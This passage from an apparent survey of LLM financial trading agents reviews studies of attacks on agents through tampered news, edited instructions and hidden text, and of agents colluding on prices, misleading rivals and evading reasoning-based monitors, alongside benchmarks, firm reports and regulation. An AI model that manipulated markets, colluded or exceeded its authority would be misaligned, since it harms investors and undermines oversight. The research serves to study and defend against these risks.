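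Ordinary business trouble may have less effect than an explicit threat. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, a 2026 study of simulated trade between agents, tested whether agents with falling revenue sent more misleading messages. The odds of misleading messages were 0.85 times as high for agents whose revenue had fallen over three days as for other agents. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.28 to 2.45, so the data are compatible with a large effect in either direction.

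### False news and tampered records

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, attacked a Bitcoin trading agent based on FinMem and InvestorBench. Their program takes real news and makes small changes, such as reversing a trend, altering a figure or naming the wrong cause. It discards versions that stray too far from the original or that a detector would flag. It also adds a bias, such as overconfidence, to the agent's own instructions. As the test goes on, it favors the kinds of change that have worked:

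weight = 1 + α × number of decisions changed so far

If α is 0.5, a type of edit that has changed four decisions gets a weight of 3, so the program picks it three times as often as one that has changed none.

The test covered 60 days in March and April 2023. The table compares the program with three general methods for producing misleading text. In the last row, the agent also received a summary of past price movements.

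| Attack | Fake share of the news the agent retrieved | Decisions changed, of 60 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.5% |
| AutoRedTrader | 69% | 16 | 22.3% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 44% | 13 | 44.2% |
| Pliny | 35% | 10 | 52.7% |
| LIFE | 73% | 9 | 39.9% |
| AutoRedTrader, with price summary | 42% | 11 | 32.3% |

AutoRedTrader changed the most decisions but lowered the agent's return by only about one percentage point, and the three weaker attacks raised it. Changing trades at random can be profitable over 60 days, so the returns don't show how much harm the fake news would do. The number of changed decisions is also hard to interpret, because an agent's decisions can vary between runs. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which leading models gave the same output on identical inputs in only 50 to 96 percent of cases. A second run on clean news would show how many of the 16 changes would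 have happened anyway.

The attacker in this experiment is also unusually powerful, since few outsiders can edit an agent's instructions or supply two thirds of what it reads. The attack still changed 14 decisions without the added bias.

In another experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, attackers altered headlines on only one day, using hidden text and lookalike letters, and lowered annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70. The TradeTrap test tampers with one part of an agent at a time. Corrupting the agent's record of its own state caused a 61 percent loss, which the agent's risk controls failed to stop.

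Quality scores can fail to detect such attacks. *Sell Me This Stock* replayed 23-turn conversations between a client and an AI financial adviser, once with correct market data and once with manipulated data. Across eight models, the usual score for recommendations barely changed, but with the manipulated data, 65 to 99 percent of turns contained advice that didn't fit the client's tolerance for risk. The score measures general relevance, and a risky stock can be as relevant to a question as a safe one.

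Checks outside the model work better than rules in its prompt. Gong, Samawi and Medda sent 36 unauthorized requests to three versions of a financial agent. The basic version accepted all 36, and a version with rules in its prompt accepted 20. In the third version, the agent could only propose an action, and an ordinary program checked its identity, limits and approvals before releasing the order. This version accepted none of the unauthorized requests and all eight legitimate ones. The test is small, but a fixed program has the advantage that nobody can persuade it to ignore a limit.

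### Uncompetitive prices without an agreement

Trading programs that each pursue their own profit can also harm a market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several reinforcement-learning algorithms trade on private information about an asset. Each algorithm tries different actions and repeats the profitable ones. Without communicating, the algorithms learned to earn higher profits than they would have under competition.

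A simplified example shows why traders can earn more by buying less. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $1 more than its price, every 100 shares they buy push the price up by $1, and they pay the final price. If they compete, each buys about 33 shares, the price rises by 67 cents, and each earns about $11. If each buys only 25, the price rises by 50 cents and each earns $12.50. Other investors lose out because the price reflects half of the private information instead of two thirds.

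Each trader is tempted to cheat, because one who buys 37.5 shares while the other buys 25 earns about $14 and leaves the other with about $9.40. Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the algorithms avoid this. The first is a price-trigger strategy, in which traders hold back until the price moves too far and then trade aggressively, which punishes the cheat. It arises when many other investors ignore information and there is so little random trading that a large price move is a clear sign of cheating. The second, which arises under other conditions, is a flaw in learning that the researchers call over-pruning. An algorithm gives up on a way of trading after bad results and doesn't try it again. Algorithms presumably give up on aggressive trading most often, because its unlucky results are worse.

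Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the researchers deny any agreement or intent. The objection concerns the word more than the result, since other investors get the same worse prices whether or not the behavior is called collusion. But it matters for the law, because a ban on secret agreements may not cover algorithms that never made one. Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* overstates the result when it says the study demonstrates an "ever-present risk", because a simulated market with a few learning algorithms can show that the effect is possible, but not that it is common.

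Language models show similar behavior, though mostly when they set prices for products. Ren and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which GPT-4 agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the prompt wording moved those prices up or down. In an auction experiment closer to a financial market, sellers colluded much more when they could send each other messages. Pressure from an authority figure also increased collusion, while regulatory oversight reduced it.

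Reading the models' reasoning is not a reliable way to detect misconduct. In one comparison, the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behavior still kept prices above the competitive level. In another study, ReguSim, language models that monitored simulated trading relied partly on names that revealed each agent's role. Without the names, their detection scores fell by 8 to 18 points, and a simple statistical detector did better.

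Agents can also profit by deliberately misleading others. Ren and colleagues describe a simulation by Byrd in which a learning algorithm traded while controlling a language model that wrote social media posts. The algorithm learned to manipulate a rival that traded on the sentiment of those posts, which raised the algorithm's profit by about 50 percent.

### Many agents, the same trade

Agents that follow the same reasoning can destabilize a market even if each behaves sensibly. Suppose 100 funds each have a 10 percent chance of selling on a bad day. If they decide independently, about ten sell. If they all use the same model and always get the same answer from it, all 100 sell on about one bad day in ten and none sell on the others. The average number of sellers is the same, but all 100 funds selling at once could cause a crash.

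Experiments have produced mixed results on how likely this is. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that language models followed the crowd less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. But Fin-Bias, another study in the survey by Ren and colleagues, found that models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. In Lopez-Lira's simulated stock market, agents with similar prompts traded similarly.

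These findings are compatible. The Federal Reserve experiment tested whether agents imitate one another, but agents can also make the same trade because they read the same report or share a prompt. Models also favor the same kinds of stocks, such as technology stocks and those of large companies. In Quant-Arena, strategies from different models ranked stocks similarly, although their portfolios shared few stocks.

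Economists have a measure of herding that compares how often funds buy or sell the same stock with how often they would by chance. None of the studies in the survey applies it to live trading by AI agents. Contests such as Alpha Arena would be a natural place to start because their trades are public.

### Auditing for risk before return

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Standard Benchmarks Fail*, argue that testers should judge financial agents first on how they can fail and only then on accuracy or profit. The first version of their paper, *Position: Standard Benchmarks Fail*, reviews eight benchmarks and finds that only one covers failures of the agent, such as inventing facts, using outdated data and following malicious prompts. Several of the other seven report volatility and drawdown, but those measure the risk of a portfolio.

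In the proposed audit, a second language model reads the record of an agent's actions and scores it from 0 to 100 on up to ten kinds of failure. Some failures concern the model itself, such as made-up facts. Others concern the sequence of steps, such as an early error that spreads to later steps, or the surrounding system, such as how the agent responds when a data feed breaks.

The evidence for this argument is weaker than the argument itself. In the first version, five models audited records that earlier researchers had labeled safe or unsafe, so the experiment tested auditors rather than trading agents. On cryptocurrency tasks, GPT-4o gave safe records an average score of 0.8 for spreading errors and unsafe ones 38.6. On bank and payment tasks, however, nine of the 45 average scores were higher for the safe records. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave safe records 37.5 for spreading errors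 and unsafe ones 23.3. None of the tasks involved writing or running a trading strategy.

The paper also discusses the view that firms can solve the problem with engineering, such as filters and further training. It responds that these fixes cover known failures, while attackers keep finding new ones. This is a fair objection to filters that look for bad text, but a weaker one to a fixed limit on orders, which works however the attacker fooled the model.

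Later benchmarks focus on safety. Besides Econ-SafeBench, they include *FinVault* (2026), which tests the security of financial agents that carry out actions, and CNFinBench, which has 29 kinds of task on expertise, independent work and integrity. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), the CNFinBench paper, found that proprietary models were the most accurate but were weak in some areas, while general open models were more evenly robust. *From Tasks to Teams* extends the audit by Chen and colleagues to groups of agents.

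Current models are better at mechanical checks than at judging claims. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) tested models on reviewing trading records. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.3 percent on the standard tasks, and GPT-5.5 averaged 85.0 percent. Models could often spot a changed risk limit, but misleading wording could lead them to accept exaggerated profit claims.

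Even a good audit score would not be enough to approve an agent for use. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) points out that in finance, a wrong tool, a wrong parameter or a missing permission can matter more than the quality of the final answer. These failures depend on the system each firm builds around the model.

### What trading firms report

Firms mostly describe language models as research tools. Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* is the most detailed account. Optiver is a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell and earns the difference between the two prices. It gave several models the exam that its interns take. The median intern scores 61 percent, and the models' performance was broadly comparable. The newer models also improved on a simulation for traders with six months' experience, but they still did worse than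 Optiver's own traders.

The models made their errors over a series of decisions. A model would adjust its price correctly after new information, trade on it, and then fail to adjust again when more information arrived. Some models correctly identified the other side as better informed but still traded at a price that gave them an expected loss. They also made smaller trades than the odds justified. An exam with one answer per question would reveal few of these errors. Optiver says it uses models widely for analysis, prototypes and teaching.

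Other firms report gains. The asset manager Quoniam added a language model to a strategy that trades on the tone of news (Lipsky, 2026, *How Quoniam boosted its sentiment strategy by adding an LLM*). The model scores the forward-looking parts of an article, which are more informative for investors than its account of past events. The hedge fund Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines say that an open model they trained further beat the leading commercial models at financial analysis (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI, Claude и Gemini уступили специализированной модели в финансовом анализе*). The firms reported these results themselves, and Bridgewater and Thinking Machines both benefit if others believe theirs.

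*New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* (Mannix, 2026), published in March by the trade publication Risk.net, reported that progress in mathematics had made language models plausible helpers in research. A longer text under the same title in WatersTechnology opens with Mark Higgins, a former co-head of quantitative research at JP Morgan. In January he used two language models to solve an options-pricing problem that had bothered him for much of his career. Currency prices and their volatility move together in a way that differs from what the usual pricing models assume. The result is impressive, but Higgins knew which problem was worth solving and could judge the answer.

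Independent evidence is more mixed. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested stock recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. The models misunderstood financial concepts, carried errors from one step to the next, and relied on outdated or invented information. With guidance and supervision, they showed some ability to beat the market. That setup is closer to how firms say they use models, with a person in charge, than to the autonomous agents that lost money in most of the live tests.

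Firms are still working out how to check what the models produce. Mannix (2026) reports in *As LLMs spread, quants confront 'lexical risk'* that users find it hard to measure the uncertainty in generative models. Articles on Risk.net's topic page *Large language models (LLMs)* recommend testing decisions one by one and treating AI agents like employees the firm can't trust. The volume of output makes checking harder. Horvath and Cesa (2026) argue in *From Navier-Stokes to manuscripts by the kilo* that finance needs trusted ways to assess where AI results come from, how reliable they are and whether they matter.

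### What supervisors expect

Supervisors have begun to address AI agents by name, but their rules differ. The table follows the survey by Ren and colleagues.

| Supervisor | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators | March 2025 | Consultation report on risks to investors and markets, and on dependence on a few model and cloud providers |
| Bank of England, financial policy committee | April 2025 | Warns that similar positions from AI trading could amplify shocks |
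| FINRA, which oversees American brokers | December 2025 | Warns of agents that exceed their authority; expects testing, monitoring and human oversight |
| ESMA, the EU's securities regulator | February 2026 | A firm stays fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others |
| Bank of England, letter to Parliament | April 2026 | Simulations, with foreign counterparts, of AI agents herding in a crisis |
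| Federal Reserve and other US bank regulators | April 2026 | New guidance on model risk leaves out generative and agentic AI |

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, has also issued guidance. A WatersTechnology article prompted by the guidance advises bank executives on introducing AI agents and stresses that the bank remains accountable.

As Ren and colleagues summarize these positions, supervisors ask for tests of the firm's own system, limits on orders, records and a responsible person. None of the positions relies on a benchmark score, so a high score on QuantEval or Quant-Arena does not help a firm satisfy a supervisor. This is sensible, because a score measures how a model performs with the benchmark's prompt and software, and a firm will use different ones.

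The gap in American rules is only partial, because banks must still follow broader rules on risk and brokers must keep records that show any later changes. But those rules assume that someone has written down the logic behind each decision, that the firm's books contain all the information the system uses, and that an approved program keeps doing the same thing. All three assumptions can fail with a trading agent, because its stated reasons may be false, its memory may hold information missing from the books, and the vendor may update the model without notice.

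### How better strategy code changes the risks

A model that writes strategies fits the existing rules better than one that chooses each trade, because it produces a fixed program that a reviewer can read, test and run again with the same result. Models that were better at coding would let researchers test more ideas and let a small fund build software that used to take a team.

Skill at writing trading code also helps people who want to cheat. In spoofing, which is illegal, a trader places large orders and cancels them before anyone can accept, so that others see demand that doesn't exist. The code for this closely resembles the code an honest market maker needs to place and cancel orders, so a model that gets better at writing one will probably get better at writing the other.

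Honest users could also end up with more faulty programs in use, even as the error rate falls. For example, if 20 percent of a firm's ten programs have a hidden fault, and a better model cuts the rate to 5 percent but leads the firm to run 100 programs, the number of faulty programs rises from two to five. Easier coding also leads to more trials, which raises the best result expected by chance. Among strategies without skill, the best of 38 has an expected one-year Sharpe ratio of about 2.2, compared with about 3.3 for the best of 1,000. If many firms use the same model, its typical mistakes could make their programs sell on the same day.

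No experiment has yet measured how large these effects are. A limit on order size, enforced outside the generated program, would stop an oversized trade whether a bug, a false headline or a dishonest user caused it, but would not stop an insider trade of a permitted size.
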